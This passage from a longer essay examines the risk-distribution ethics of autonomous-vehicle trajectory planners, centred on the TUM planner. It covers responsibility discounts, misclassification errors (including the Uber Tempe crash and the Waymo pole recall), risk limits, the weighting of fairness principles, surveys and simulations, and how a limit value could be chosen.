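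The size of the discount should depend on the violation. Geisslinger considers omitting a turn signal less serious than running a red light, but he leaves the values of r to future research. When one vehicle might rear-end another, the planner also uses reachable sets to assign responsibility to the vehicle behind.

Motor vehicles get a small r however well their drivers behave, and it grows with the vehicle's mass. Geisslinger and colleagues compare this to strict liability, under which someone who creates a danger is liable for it even without fault. They point out that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motorised road users. If a car had a standing r of 0.05, a risk of 0.001 to the people in it would count as 0.00095. That reduction would change the choice between two trajectories only when they were nearly equal.

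A vehicle's mass is a poor guide to how much protection its occupants deserve. If a planner gave less weight to harm in heavier vehicles, harm to a passenger on a full bus would count less than harm to a driver alone in a small car, even though the passenger probably brings less danger into traffic.

The discount does not affect the risk limit. The planner compares each person's full risk with the limit, so a trajectory that exposes a jaywalker to a risk of 0.0015 fails a limit of 0.001 whatever the value of r. This seems right, since otherwise someone who broke a traffic rule would lose part of the protection that the limit is supposed to guarantee.

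### The careless pedestrian and the fleeing one

A pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is running for his life can make the same movements. Both then get the same reachable set and the same discount, although only the careless one is to blame. Geisslinger and colleagues raise this case and agree with the philosopher Antti Kauppinen that moral responsibility can be arbitrarily complex to determine. They reply that an algorithm can use only the limited information that is technically available, and that a perfect solution will probably never exist, but that engineers should still start building ethical considerations into the software.

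This is a good answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it does not show that an imperfect discount is better than none. Setting r = 0 for everyone would sometimes favor careless people too much at the expense of others, while a discount would sometimes count an innocent person's risk at less than its full value. Which error is worse depends on how often people have a valid excuse for breaking traffic rules, and the planner has no data on that.

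Children make the problem harder. A five-year-old who chases a ball into the road is outside the legal reachable set, just like an adult who ignores the traffic, but most people would say the child bears no responsibility. To exempt the child, the planner would have to consider age, which Geisslinger and colleagues excluded. In an unavoidable choice between two lives, the exemption would also seem to be the kind of weighting by personal characteristics that the EU forbids. The planner could avoid the conflict by applying no discount to any pedestrian, but it would then lose one of the main uses of the principle.

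Geisslinger and colleagues also hope that the discount will discourage people from abusing the AV's caution, for example by stepping in front of it because they know it will stop. That seems doubtful, because the AV would still brake for them, and a pedestrian could hardly notice that the planner had given their risk less weight when comparing two trajectories. Geisslinger admits that people may see the discount as a punishment and suggests describing it as a duty to avoid the collision, as in right-of-way rules.

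So far the discount is mostly a proposal. Geisslinger's survey was designed to find weights for the planner's other principles of risk distribution, not values of r. The group also left responsibility out of its test in 2,000 simulated scenarios because the road users followed fixed movements and did not interact with the AV.

### A cyclist with the wrong label

The risk limit still protects a person if the planner misjudges responsibility, but not if it mistakes a cyclist for a car.

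In the close pass, trajectory A, the cyclist's risk of 0.006 × 0.25 = 0.0015 exceeds a limit of 0.001. Now suppose that the perception software labels the cyclist as a car. The planner switches to the harm curve for people with a protective shell. It also replaces a mass of 90 kg with something like 1,500 kg, so that the expected velocity change at a closing speed of 10 m/s drops from 9.4 to 5 m/s. If the two errors together reduce the harm to 0.025, the calculated risk is

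0.006 × 0.025 = 0.00015

and A passes with plenty of room. The cyclist is in exactly as much danger as before.

An underestimate of one third, much smaller than this one, would have the same effect, because at a collision probability of 0.006, any harm estimate below 0.167 brings the computed risk under the limit.

The same label raises the estimated risk to the AV's occupants, because the planner now models a collision with something as heavy as their own car. Their estimated harm in that collision rises from 0.015 to 0.025, and their total risk in A rises from 0.00015 to 0.00021. This is still far below the limit, so the limit still allows A. The wrong label also lowers the sum of the three risks in A from 0.00171 to 0.00042. This makes A appear almost five times as safe as the wide pass, B, so the cost function favors A more than it would with the correct label.

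In this example the collision probability stays the same, because the Munich planner's forecast does not depend on the class. Other systems forecast a road user's movements partly from the class, so a wrong label can make a person seem to be in no danger, even if the system's injury model is perfect.

### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, a modified Volvo SUV being tested by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct how the driving system had classified her.

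The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). It could classify objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other" (unknown), but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the SUV |
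| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, on its path |

The class determined the forecast in two ways. The system assigned a typical goal to each vehicle or bicycle in a lane, usually to follow the lane, but treated an "other" object as stationary. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the class changed, although a few consecutive positions would have shown that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

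The system recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that she was in the SUV's path, too late to avoid her within its braking limits. It was designed to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. The operator had been looking down for most of the preceding five seconds.

Rough calculations from the recorded speeds put the SUV about 50 metres away when the system first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, and its stopping distance at about 42 metres within the system's own limits of 7 m/s² for braking and 5 m/s³ for jerk. If the system had kept her history and forecast her path correctly at that moment, the SUV would have had enough room to stop, even with the wrong class.

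Uber's system did not calculate risk the way the Munich planner does, but the same forecasting errors would make a risk limit ineffective. If the forecast places a pedestrian in the next lane or leaves her standing still, the collision probability is close to 0, and so is the risk, even if the harm is estimated correctly. Every trajectory then stays within the limit until she is directly in front of the vehicle.

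According to the NTSB, the system failed to classify her correctly because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and its designers had not provided for jaywalking pedestrians. They had in effect built an assumption of lawful behaviour into its perception and forecasting. A legal reachable set contains a similar assumption. Signs at the site prohibited crossing, so a collision there would probably lie outside any pedestrian's set. But the Munich planner uses that set only to weight risks, and forecasts people's movements separately. It could therefore give less weight to the risk to her while still predicting her path, a much less dangerous error than the one the NTSB describes.

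After the crash Uber changed the system so that it keeps an object's history when the class changes.

### Waymo's utility pole

On 21 May 2024 an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was injured. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator, covers 672 vehicles and lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface. The perception system had given the pole a low damage score. The pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else near it that the car would have avoided.

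Waymo did not define the damage score or say what caused the defect. The name suggests an estimate of how much damage a collision with the object would do, similar to harm in the Munich planner. If so, the car detected the pole but treated it as something it could hit without doing much damage.

The Munich harm formula shows how this could happen. If a 1,500 kg car hits an immovable pole at 10 m/s, its occupants' velocity changes by 10 m/s. If the planner misclassifies the pole as a 20 kg bush, it calculates a velocity change of 20/1,520 of that, or about 0.13 m/s. The planner may then accept a high collision probability, because it multiplies that probability by a near-zero harm estimate.

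A score of this kind is useful because a car that refused to touch anything would stop for every plastic bag and overhanging twig. But the lower the score, the fewer chances the rest of the system has to correct it if it is wrong. In the alley, a hard edge in the map would have kept the car away from the pole regardless of the score. Waymo responded by updating the software to improve the response to poles and adding hard edges around them to the map. All affected vehicles had both changes by 6 June.

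*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a blog post, suggests that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that pulling over combined with a misleading map caused the crash. The post also raises the question of how a low damage score for utility poles could get through peer review, simulation and road testing, which the recall report leaves open. The error may have had no effect on most drives because the other three conditions rarely held together. A wrong class can stay in a system for a long time if it only matters when the vehicle has a reason to drive close to the object.

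### People the system detects less reliably

If the perception system misses an object, the object gets no class and the planner calculates no risk for it. If the system misses some groups of people more often than others, the same risk limit protects those groups less, even though the planner never uses age or any other personal trait.

Children are an obvious concern, because they are smaller than adults and parked cars hide them more easily. Suppose that, at the distance where the AV has to decide, a detector misses 2 per cent of adults and 4 per cent of children. Assume also that a pass puts a risk of 0.0005 on a pedestrian the AV has detected and 0.05 on one it has missed. The average risk is then

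adults: 0.98 × 0.0005 + 0.02 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0015

children: 0.96 × 0.0005 + 0.04 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0025

The planner would record 0.0005 for every pedestrian, well within a limit of 0.001. These figures are invented, but they show that missed detections can account for most of the real risk even when they are rare, and that the planner's records would not show the difference between the groups.

To find such a difference, engineers have to label the people in their test data by age, a trait the planner must ignore on the road. The EU ban doesn't prevent this labeling, because it covers how the driving system weighs lives, not how a manufacturer tests the system.

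Tests can reveal a gap only for the groups they include. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, found that the provisions on assessing compliance in the draft EU rules did not systematically include wheelchair users or e-scooter riders, although both are common in cities. In principle, manufacturers should cover these groups when they derive test scenarios for the area where the vehicle will operate. But ETSC objected that the draft did not explicitly require anyone to validate the system's performance around them.

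### When the class is uncertain

A classifier usually produces a probability for each class, and the planner need not act as if the most probable one were certain. One remedy is to average the harm over the classes:

H = Σ P(c) × H(c)

where P(c) is the probability of class c and H(c) is the harm if that class is correct. If the classifier gives the cyclist a 70 per cent chance of being a cyclist and a 30 per cent chance of being a car, the harm is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.025 ≈ 0.18. The risk in A is then about 0.0011, and the planner rejects it. At 60 per cent, the harm falls to 0.16 and the risk to 0.00096, so A passes. The planner would accept the close pass although it considered the object more likely to be a cyclist than a car.

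When the class also affects the forecast, the planner has to calculate the risk for each class and then average the risks, rather than average collision probability and harm separately. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a pedestrian who is crossing the road, with a collision probability of 0.2 and a harm of 0.8, or a car in the next lane, with a probability of 0.001 and a harm of 0.05. The average risk is 0.08. If the planner instead multiplied the average probability by the average harm, it would get 0.043, just over half as much, because it would ignore that the higher probability and the greater harm both belong to the pedestrian.

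The alternative is to assume the most vulnerable plausible class, counting as plausible, for example, any class with a probability of at least 5 per cent. The planner would then use a harm of 0.25 and reject A even if it estimated that the object was probably a car. The worst case is a cyclist when the planner calculates the risk to the person in or on the unknown object, but a heavy truck when it calculates the risk to the AV's occupants. A cautious planner would have to use both assumptions at once, although they cannot both be true.

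This remedy protects people better when the classifier is uncertain, but it makes the AV slower and less predictable. If the classifier gives a cardboard box a 5 per cent chance of being a child, the AV may brake hard and endanger the people behind it. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second suppression of braking because it was concerned about false alarms. If a system raises too many false alarms, its developers may be tempted to add a similar delay, which can be worse than a less cautious assumption about the class.

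It therefore makes sense for the planner to use both remedies. The limit is meant to protect each individual, so the planner should check trajectories against it assuming the most vulnerable plausible class. It should then compare the trajectories that pass using the average over the possible classes, because a worst-case assumption about one uncertain object could shift risk onto people whose class is clear.

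Both remedies fail when the system assigns almost no probability to the correct class. This can happen because the classifier is overconfident or, as in Tempe, because the designers did not account for such a person in that place. The planner then needs evidence that does not depend on the label. If an object's successive positions lead across the road, the planner has reason to slow down, whether the object is a pedestrian, a bicycle or something the system cannot classify.

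## Rejecting trajectories above the limit and choosing among the rest

Once the planner has estimated the risk each candidate trajectory poses to each person, it has to choose a trajectory. The TUM planner sorts the candidates into four validity levels and selects the lowest-cost candidate from the highest level that isn't empty. The risk limit, R_max, separates the top level from the one below it.

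### The filter and its fallback

The lowest level contains trajectories that the vehicle cannot physically drive, such as a turn too tight for its speed. The second level contains trajectories on which the planner expects a collision. The third contains trajectories that pass both checks but exceed R_max. Trajectories on the top level pass all the checks, and Geisslinger calls them valid.

He writes the rule for the limit as follows, where U is the set of trajectories that the planner checks and U_V is the set from which it then chooses:

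U_V = {u ∈ U : R(u) ≤ R_max}, if at least one u in U meets the limit

U_V = U, otherwise

The second line is the fallback, which brings all candidates back into consideration if none meets the limit. Given the four levels, "all" must mean the candidates that passed the physical and collision checks, because a trajectory the car cannot drive is useless even in an emergency. If every drivable candidate leads to a collision, the planner goes down one more level and chooses among those.

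The cost function changes too:

J = w_R J_Risk + w_M J_Mobility + w_C J_Comfort, if at least one trajectory meets the limit

J = J_Risk, otherwise

In the fallback, the AV can therefore brake as hard as its tyres allow without a penalty for discomfort or lost time. Both penalties apply again as soon as a candidate meets the limit.

The limit is thus a priority rule rather than a hard bound. The AV must not choose a trajectory above R_max while it has one below, but it might not have one. If the cyclist falls directly in front of the AV, every candidate may put a risk of 0.05 on them, and the AV still has to choose one. Staying within the limit in one round of planning also doesn't ensure that the AV can do so in the next. An oncoming car may come round a bend when the AV is already beside the cyclist, and dropping back may then be as risky as going on.

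With a limit of 0.001 per person, the close pass, A, fails because it puts a risk of 0.0015 on the cyclist. The wide pass, B, meets the limit because its highest individual risk is 0.00095, to the AV's occupants. Staying behind, C, is well below the limit. The filter rejects A and keeps B and C, even though B has a higher total risk (0.00265) than A (0.00171).

This result depends on whose risk R(u) is. The planner has calculated one risk for each person, but the formula contains only one number. If R(u) were the risk to the AV's occupants, A would pass at 0.00015 and the limit would not protect the cyclist at all. If it were the total risk, A and B would both fail. The limit separates A from B only if R(u) is the highest risk to any one person:

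R(u) = max over i of R_i(u)

Geisslinger and colleagues combine collisions only for the AV when they apply the limit. This suggests that they check the other road users as well, since otherwise they would hardly need to single out the AV. They also say that setting the value is in the interest of all road users, not only those who use AVs. But the formula doesn't specify whether the limit applies to every road user, so a developer who adopts it should write the maximum risk across all road users into it.

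A strict threshold also has odd effects close to the limit. Suppose one trajectory puts a risk of 0.00099 on each of five people, while another puts 0.00101 on one person and almost none on the other four. The planner has to reject the second, although its total risk is only about a fifth as high. The estimates are far too rough for the difference between 0.00099 and 0.00101 to mean anything. Switching between cost functions could also make the ride jerky. If the best candidates lie near R_max, the planner may ignore comfort in one round and count it again in the next, so that the AV brakes, eases off and brakes again.

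In the fallback, the planner has no preference for any manoeuvre, so the AV swerves if that has a lower risk cost than braking in its lane. In *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair on moral dilemmas and self-driving cars, and argues that AVs should brake by default in crash scenarios rather than take evasive action. Other people can anticipate braking, and it does not require the software to weigh one person's risk against another's in the situations where its estimates are probably worst. But a planner that always brakes will sometimes hit somebody it could have avoided by steering into an empty lane. A reasonable compromise would be to let the AV swerve only if that is much less risky than braking.

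### Three ways to compare distributions of risk

Trajectories B and C are both within the limit, so the planner has to compare their costs. Geisslinger took ideas for the risk cost from other distribution problems, such as how to divide money or allocate donor organs. He notes that the amount of money or number of organs is usually fixed, whereas an AV's choice changes the total risk as well as its distribution. He also notes that risk has two components, probability and harm, which a designer may want to treat separately.

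His risk cost contains three main terms. The Bayes principle, which is utilitarian, calls for the lowest total risk, and the planner measures it as the average over all n road users:

J_B = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

The equality principle calls for small differences between people. Its cost is the average difference over all pairs:

J_E = Σ |R_i − R_j| / (n(n − 1)/2), summed over all pairs i < j

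The maximin principle calls for the least bad worst case. It considers only the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however improbable the collision:

J_M = (max over i of H_i)^γ, with γ ≥ 1

Since harms are usually much larger numbers than risks, the exponent γ brings this term down to a similar size. The planner weights the three terms by w_B, w_E and w_M, adds them, and subtracts the responsibility discount.

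Geisslinger constructed three cases with two people each to show why he combines the principles. In each case, one principle applied on its own selects option A, which he expects many people to reject.

| Principle that selects A | Option A: probability × harm for each person | Option B: probability × harm for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 50% × 1.0 and 0% × 0 | 50% × 0.6 and 50% × 0.6 |
| Equality | 100% × 1.0 and 100% × 1.0 | 10% × 0.1 and 0% × 0 |
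| Maximin | 100% × 0.6 and 100% × 0.5 | 50% × 1.0 and 50% × 1.0 |

In the case against the Bayes principle, the total risk is 0.5 in A and 0.6 in B, so the principle puts all the risk on one person to lower the total by 0.1. In the equality case, which is the most extreme, both people are certain to suffer the greatest possible harm in A. The equality principle still ranks A above B because the two risks are equal in A, while in B one person has a risk of 0.01 and the other has none.

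The maximin example is less convincing. Option A has a slightly higher total risk, 1.1 instead of 1.0, but it spares both people a 50% chance of the worst possible injury, and choosing it doesn't seem unreasonable. A better objection to maximin would use a small probability. A planner following maximin would injure somebody with certainty at a harm of 0.6 rather than accept a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.7.

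A limit of 0.001 would not help in any of these cases. Even the mildest option, B in the equality case, puts a risk of 0.01 on one person, so the planner would be in its fallback and the risk cost would decide alone. Behind the cyclist, the same terms give the following costs:

| Option | Average risk, J_B | Average difference, J_E |
|---|---|---|
| A: close pass | 0.00057 | 0.00096 |
| B: wide pass | 0.00088 | 0.00010 |
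| C: stay behind | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

Maximin cannot distinguish A from B. The worst harm in both is 0.6, from a head-on collision, and the term does not account for this collision being fifteen times as likely in B. Taken literally, the formula could assign the same worst case to C, because the forecast never puts the probability of a head-on collision at exactly zero. A designer therefore has to choose a probability below which a collision no longer counts.

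With equal weights, B has a lower risk cost than A, because the close pass puts much more risk on the cyclist than on anyone else. The order reverses with the weights that Geisslinger later derived from a survey (0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin). Without the maximin term, A's risk cost is then about 0.00042 and B's is about 0.00048. Only the limit would prevent the planner from ranking the close pass above the wide one.

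C has by far the lowest risk cost, so whether the AV overtakes depends on how much weight the designer gives to progress. With a large enough weight, the AV would choose B, which puts three people close to the limit, even though C keeps everyone far below it. Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the TUM planner because its ethical framework does not specify whether the AV must meet any standard of travel efficiency. In his simulations, Geisslinger set the weights for speed and lane position by experiment and did not optimise them.

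### Side effects of averaging

The Bayes term is an average so that the cost does not grow with the number of people in the scene. Dividing by n does not affect a comparison of risk alone, because all candidates in the same scene have the same n, but it matters when the planner weighs risk against time. In a scene with three road users, the cyclist's risk of 0.0015 adds 0.0005 to the average. If the planner also counts 47 pedestrians on the pavement who are in no danger, the same risk adds only 0.00003, while the value of the time saved stays the same. The AV would accept more risk to the cyclist for the same time saved on a crowded street than on a quiet one.

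The limit corrects this because the planner compares the cyclist's own risk with R_max, no matter how many other people are nearby. The equality term doesn't correct it, since its divisor grows with the number of pairs.

The equality term can also make the planner choose a trajectory that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose the person with the lowest risk in a scene gets an additional risk x, small enough that their risk is still the lowest, and nobody else's risk changes. The average risk rises by x/n. That person's risk moves closer to everyone else's, so the average difference falls by 2x/n. If w_E is more than half of w_B, the total risk cost falls.

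A planner that penalizes unequal risk can prefer a trajectory that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. This is the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer can rule the effect out by keeping w_E, the weight on equality, at or below half of w_B, the weight on overall risk. The survey weights stay within that limit, because 0.12 is well below half of 0.53, but the equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their 2022 simulations don't. The effect may still have been small in practice, because real trajectories rarely differ only in one person's risk.

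### Asking people how to share risk

To find the weights, Geisslinger ran an online survey, the TUM Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Participants answered nine questions, each with two options that gave two people different collision probabilities and harms. The questions did not mention cars or roads, and participants judged from the outside, without knowing or choosing which person they would be. Geisslinger based this on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, the idea that people choose fair rules when they don't know which position they will occupy.

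In option A of one question, person 1 has an 80 per cent chance of a harm of 0.6, and person 2 is safe. In option B, person 1 has a 70 per cent chance of a harm of 0.4, and person 2 has a 20 per cent chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 in both options. The difference between the two people's risks is 0.48 in A and 0.08 in B, while the worst harm is 0.6 in A and 1.0 in B. A participant who chooses A accepts 0.4 more inequality to reduce the worst harm by 0.4, and so gives maximin more weight than equality.

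Each answer rules out some combinations of the three weights, which must add up to 1. For each participant, a program tried all combinations in steps of 0.01 and kept the one that contradicted the nine answers least. If several combinations fitted all nine answers, it took the centre of the region they formed.

Geisslinger excluded participants who had answered any question in less than two seconds, which left 247 of the 273. On average, they gave 53.5 per cent of the weight to Bayes, 34.7 per cent to maximin and 11.7 per cent to equality. For 80.6 per cent of the participants, some combination of weights fitted all nine answers, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers, so the three principles describe most of these people's choices quite well. They fitted 29 participants poorly, and none of the 29 explained how they had decided, although they were invited to.

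It is much less certain that these averages are the right weights for a car. Geisslinger advertised the survey on LinkedIn and in the journal article about the planner. About 80 per cent of participants were men, most were between 20 and 30, and Germans were by far the largest group. Participants also disagreed widely. Individual weights for maximin ranged over about 85 percentage points, and no single combination of weights dominated, so few participants may have held the average view.

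The weights also mean something different in the planner than in the survey. The survey question uses probabilities between 20 and 80 per cent, except for the person who is safe, and doesn't discount the worst harm. On the road, collision probabilities are often below 1 in 100, so the planner has to shrink the maximin term with the exponent γ. For example, an exponent of about 13.5 would turn a harm of 0.6 into a cost of 0.001. Reducing the worst harm from 0.6 to 0.5 would then cut the maximin cost by more than 90 per cent, compared with a sixth in the survey. Using a weight of 0.35 from the survey therefore doesn't guarantee that the planner will make the same trade-offs as the participants.

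The participants also could not say whether they wanted a limit, because they chose between two distributions of risk and neither answer meant that a certain level was too high for anyone. To study R_max, researchers would have to ask people when they would give up time or accept more total risk to keep one person below a given level.

The survey did not measure what people would accept as passengers either, because the participants were outside observers. Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl's *The Risk Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) is more relevant to that question. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite it as evidence that people put themselves at some risk for the benefit of others. The answer may differ between countries, but the TUM survey had too few participants from outside Germany to test this. In 2025, Krügel and Uhl published an international survey on preferences about sharing risk.

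How much such a survey should count is disputed. Hölzer reports that Paulo and Kirchmair believe neither philosophical theory nor majority opinion can settle these questions alone, and that regulators need a sensible way to take account of both. Geisslinger's procedure does this to some extent, since he chose the principles from theory and let participants set only their weights. But this meant they could not vote for a principle he had left out.

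### Three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Before the survey, Geisslinger and colleagues had compared three planners in simulation. The "ethical" planner used the Bayes, equality and maximin terms with equal weights. The "selfish" planner minimised only the AV's own risk, and the "standard" planner did not consider risk. They ran all three on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic scenes for testing planners. They published the settings for all three with their code, so other researchers can repeat the comparison, which needs about 200 gigabytes of storage for the log files.

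Each scenario gives the AV a starting position and a goal. The other road users follow fixed paths, either recorded in real traffic or created by hand, and do not react to the AV. This makes the planners easy to compare, because each one faces identical traffic. However, if the AV slows down, the car behind may drive into it. The planners ran without the responsibility discount because the AV alone has to avoid every collision.

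The scenarios are also much more dangerous than ordinary traffic. Their designers deliberately made many of them critical. In a 2023 competition on CommonRoad scenarios, the winning programs solved only 36 per cent in one phase and 50 per cent in the other.

Most of the risks were close to zero for all three planners, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, had lower values than the standard planner for every group. They exposed the AV to similar risks, but the ethical planner exposed other road users to much less risk than the selfish one did, especially pedestrians and cyclists. This supports the idea that a planner can protect people outside the car while adding little risk for those inside. However, the 100 highest values may come from only a few scenes, since one dangerous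 scene can produce high risks in many successive rounds of planning.

The simulated accidents, a more direct test, broadly confirmed the pattern in the 2022 comparison, but the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to people outside the AV. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

Geisslinger repeated the comparison with the survey weights in his dissertation. The ethical planner's average risk to the AV was 3.42 × 10⁻⁵, about 50 per cent higher than the selfish planner's 2.29 × 10⁻⁵. Over all the accidents, the ethical planner caused 0.51 more harm to the AV's occupants and 0.84 less to everyone else, so total harm fell from 15.54 to 15.21.

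Because harm in this model is the probability of a serious injury, these totals correspond to roughly fifteen expected serious injuries in 2,000 scenarios. The difference of 0.33 is a third of one injury, or about 2 per cent, and one collision more or less could reverse it. The shift is in the direction expected from the cost function, but there are too few accidents to establish its size.

Geisslinger also tested planners that used only one principle. The Bayes planner caused the least total harm, 14.90. The equality planner caused the least harm to vulnerable road users, 0.89, compared with 1.58 for Bayes and 1.50 for the planner that combined the principles with the survey weights. Compared with Bayes, the combined planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by only 0.08 and raised total harm by 0.31. If protecting vulnerable road users is the main reason for departing from the lowest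 total risk, the survey weights provide very little of that protection.

The maximin planner produced the highest individual risks of the three single-principle planners in every group, with values above 0.3 for people outside the AV, even though maximin is meant to protect whoever is worst off. This is probably because maximin ignores probability, so the planner accepts a very likely collision to make an unlikely one slightly less severe.

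None of these comparisons tests the limit. The 2022 paper left the value of R_max open, and Geisslinger added a limit to the ethical planner only in a separate experiment. The simulations do indicate that a cost function alone, even one designed for fairness, can leave individual people with risks hundreds of times higher than 0.001. In scenarios this hard, many such cases may have had no acceptable alternative, in which case a planner with a limit would also have used its fallback.

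### The dispute over the principles

TUM announced the planner on Presseportal, a German press release service, as the first ethical algorithm to distribute levels of risk fairly. Kirchmair and Paulo criticised it in *Taking Ethics Seriously in AV Trajectory Planning Algorithms* (2023), a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the journal that had published the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

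Geisslinger's three cases depend on the principles conflicting, and he treats the conflict as the reason for combining them, in line with the European Commission's expert group, which recommended shared principles for managing risk. But adding the principles together as weighted terms changes what they require. Maximin originally rules out greater harm to the worst-off person in exchange for benefits to others, but with a weight of 0.35 it allows this if the benefits are large enough. Although the result may be a sensible compromise, a designer can't defend it by citing the authority of each principle, because the planner follows none of them.

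Rawls's justification for maximin does not apply to a planner. He used the principle to argue about the basic institutions of a society, and he imagined people who could not reliably estimate how likely they were to end up in each position, so it was reasonable for them to concentrate on the worst outcome. A planner, however, calculates a probability for every collision, and a term in its cost function that ignores those probabilities needs another justification. One possible justification is that the probabilities may be wrong. If the planner underestimates the small probability of a terrible crash, a term based on harm will still give that crash some weight.

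The equality principle raises a similar doubt. Geisslinger describes it as the default in social settings where cooperation and harmony are the main goals. Equal shares make sense when a group divides something its members own together, but a cyclist has no obvious interest in the oncoming driver's risk being as high as their own. The cyclist can reasonably demand that their own risk stays low and that nobody raises it just to save a little time. The limit addresses the first demand more directly than any of the three cost terms do. Whether the second is met depends on how heavily the cost function weights progress.

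## Choosing the number for the limit

The limit of 0.001 in the cyclist example is invented, and the planner would apply any other value in the same way. With a limit of 0.0005, the wide pass (B) also fails and the AV has to stay behind the cyclist. With a limit of 0.002, even the close pass (A) is acceptable.

People usually justify a limit with a rate, such as deaths per year or injuries per hour. The planner needs a probability for a single two-second plan, so an engineer has to convert the rate first.

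### From an hourly rate to a two-second plan

An hour holds 1,800 separate two-second windows. If the AV exposes somebody to a risk of 0.000001 in each one, the expected number of serious injuries is 1,800 × 0.000001 = 0.0018 per hour, or one in about 556 hours of driving. This holds even if the risks in different windows depend on each other, because expected numbers add. An AV that reached a limit of 0.001 in every window would seriously injure 1.8 people an hour on average.

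The planner replans ten times a second, so it makes 36,000 plans an hour rather than 1,800. Adding up the risk from all of them would give 0.036 instead of 0.0018, which is twenty times too much. If the AV draws level with the cyclist twelve seconds into a drive, that moment lies within twenty successive plans, and each may assign the cyclist a risk of 0.0008. The AV passes the cyclist only once, so the risk is still about 0.0008, not 0.016. The AV also drives only the first tenth of a second of each plan, and it may drop back before it reaches the dangerous part.

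Counting one plan in twenty avoids most of this error, but a pass that begins in one window and ends in the next can still count twice.

### The human driver's record

The most familiar benchmark is the human driver. Each year, about 40,000 people die on US roads and Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles. At an average of 40 mph, that distance takes 80 billion hours, so there are about 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. The TUM planner's risk is a probability of serious injury, not of death. If we assume five serious injuries for every death, human drivers cause 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ serious injuries per hour, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per two-second window.

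The human rate is an average over all driving, most of which is uneventful, while a limit applies to the worst plan the AV may choose, so the limit can be much higher than the average. An AV that reached a limit of 10⁻⁶ once every 24 minutes, and posed no risk in between, would match the human rate. With a limit of 0.001, it could reach the limit only once every 400 hours. To derive a limit from the human rate, an engineer has to know how often the AV will come close to that limit.

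It is also unclear which human driver to use as the benchmark. Koopman (2024), an engineer who specialises in AV safety, notes that 28 per cent of US road deaths involve alcohol or other impairment and 26 per cent involve speeding. A 60-year-old drives about 3.5 times as safely as a 16-year-old, and deaths per mile differ between US states by a factor of 3.4. If the last two differences multiplied, they would move the benchmark by a factor of about twelve.

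Even a perfect benchmark would cover only the total. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a scenario in which AVs replace all human drivers and US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child on a marked crosswalk in a school zone, hit by an AV that was speeding and ran a red light. Hardly anyone would call this safe, despite the lower total. A limit for each road user would prevent these deaths if each child faced a high risk from a single trajectory, but if the deaths came from a great many trajectories with a tiny risk each, every trajectory could meet the limit.

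### Risks, benefits and what people accept

In *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), Geisslinger's group borrowed risk-benefit analysis from the approval of medicines, where a regulator may approve a drug with dangerous side effects if it helps patients enough. The group made what it called a first attempt to quantify an accepted risk for AVs, by comparing them with other kinds of transport and allowing for ethical and psychological effects on acceptance.

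Unlike a crash rate, a risk-benefit analysis can give a figure for a single manoeuvre. Suppose a pass saves the AV's occupants 30 seconds, their time is worth €15 an hour, and society values preventing a serious injury at €500,000. The time saved is worth €0.125, so the pass is worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.125/500,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the total risk. This figure rises with the time saved, so it works more like a price for risk than a limit.

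The comparison with medicine is also weakest on the point that matters most to the cyclist, which is who bears the risk. A patient who takes a drug gets its benefit and bears its side effects, but when a car overtakes a cyclist, the occupants save the 30 seconds and the cyclist bears much of the risk.

*Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) relies on the principle that, other things being equal, we should reduce the risk of death and injury on the roads if we can keep all or most of the benefits of car travel. This principle does not require putting a price on injuries. Applied to the planner, it would mean lowering the limit until trips become noticeably slower. That is a sensible procedure for fleet designers, although "most of the benefits" leaves them a lot of discretion.

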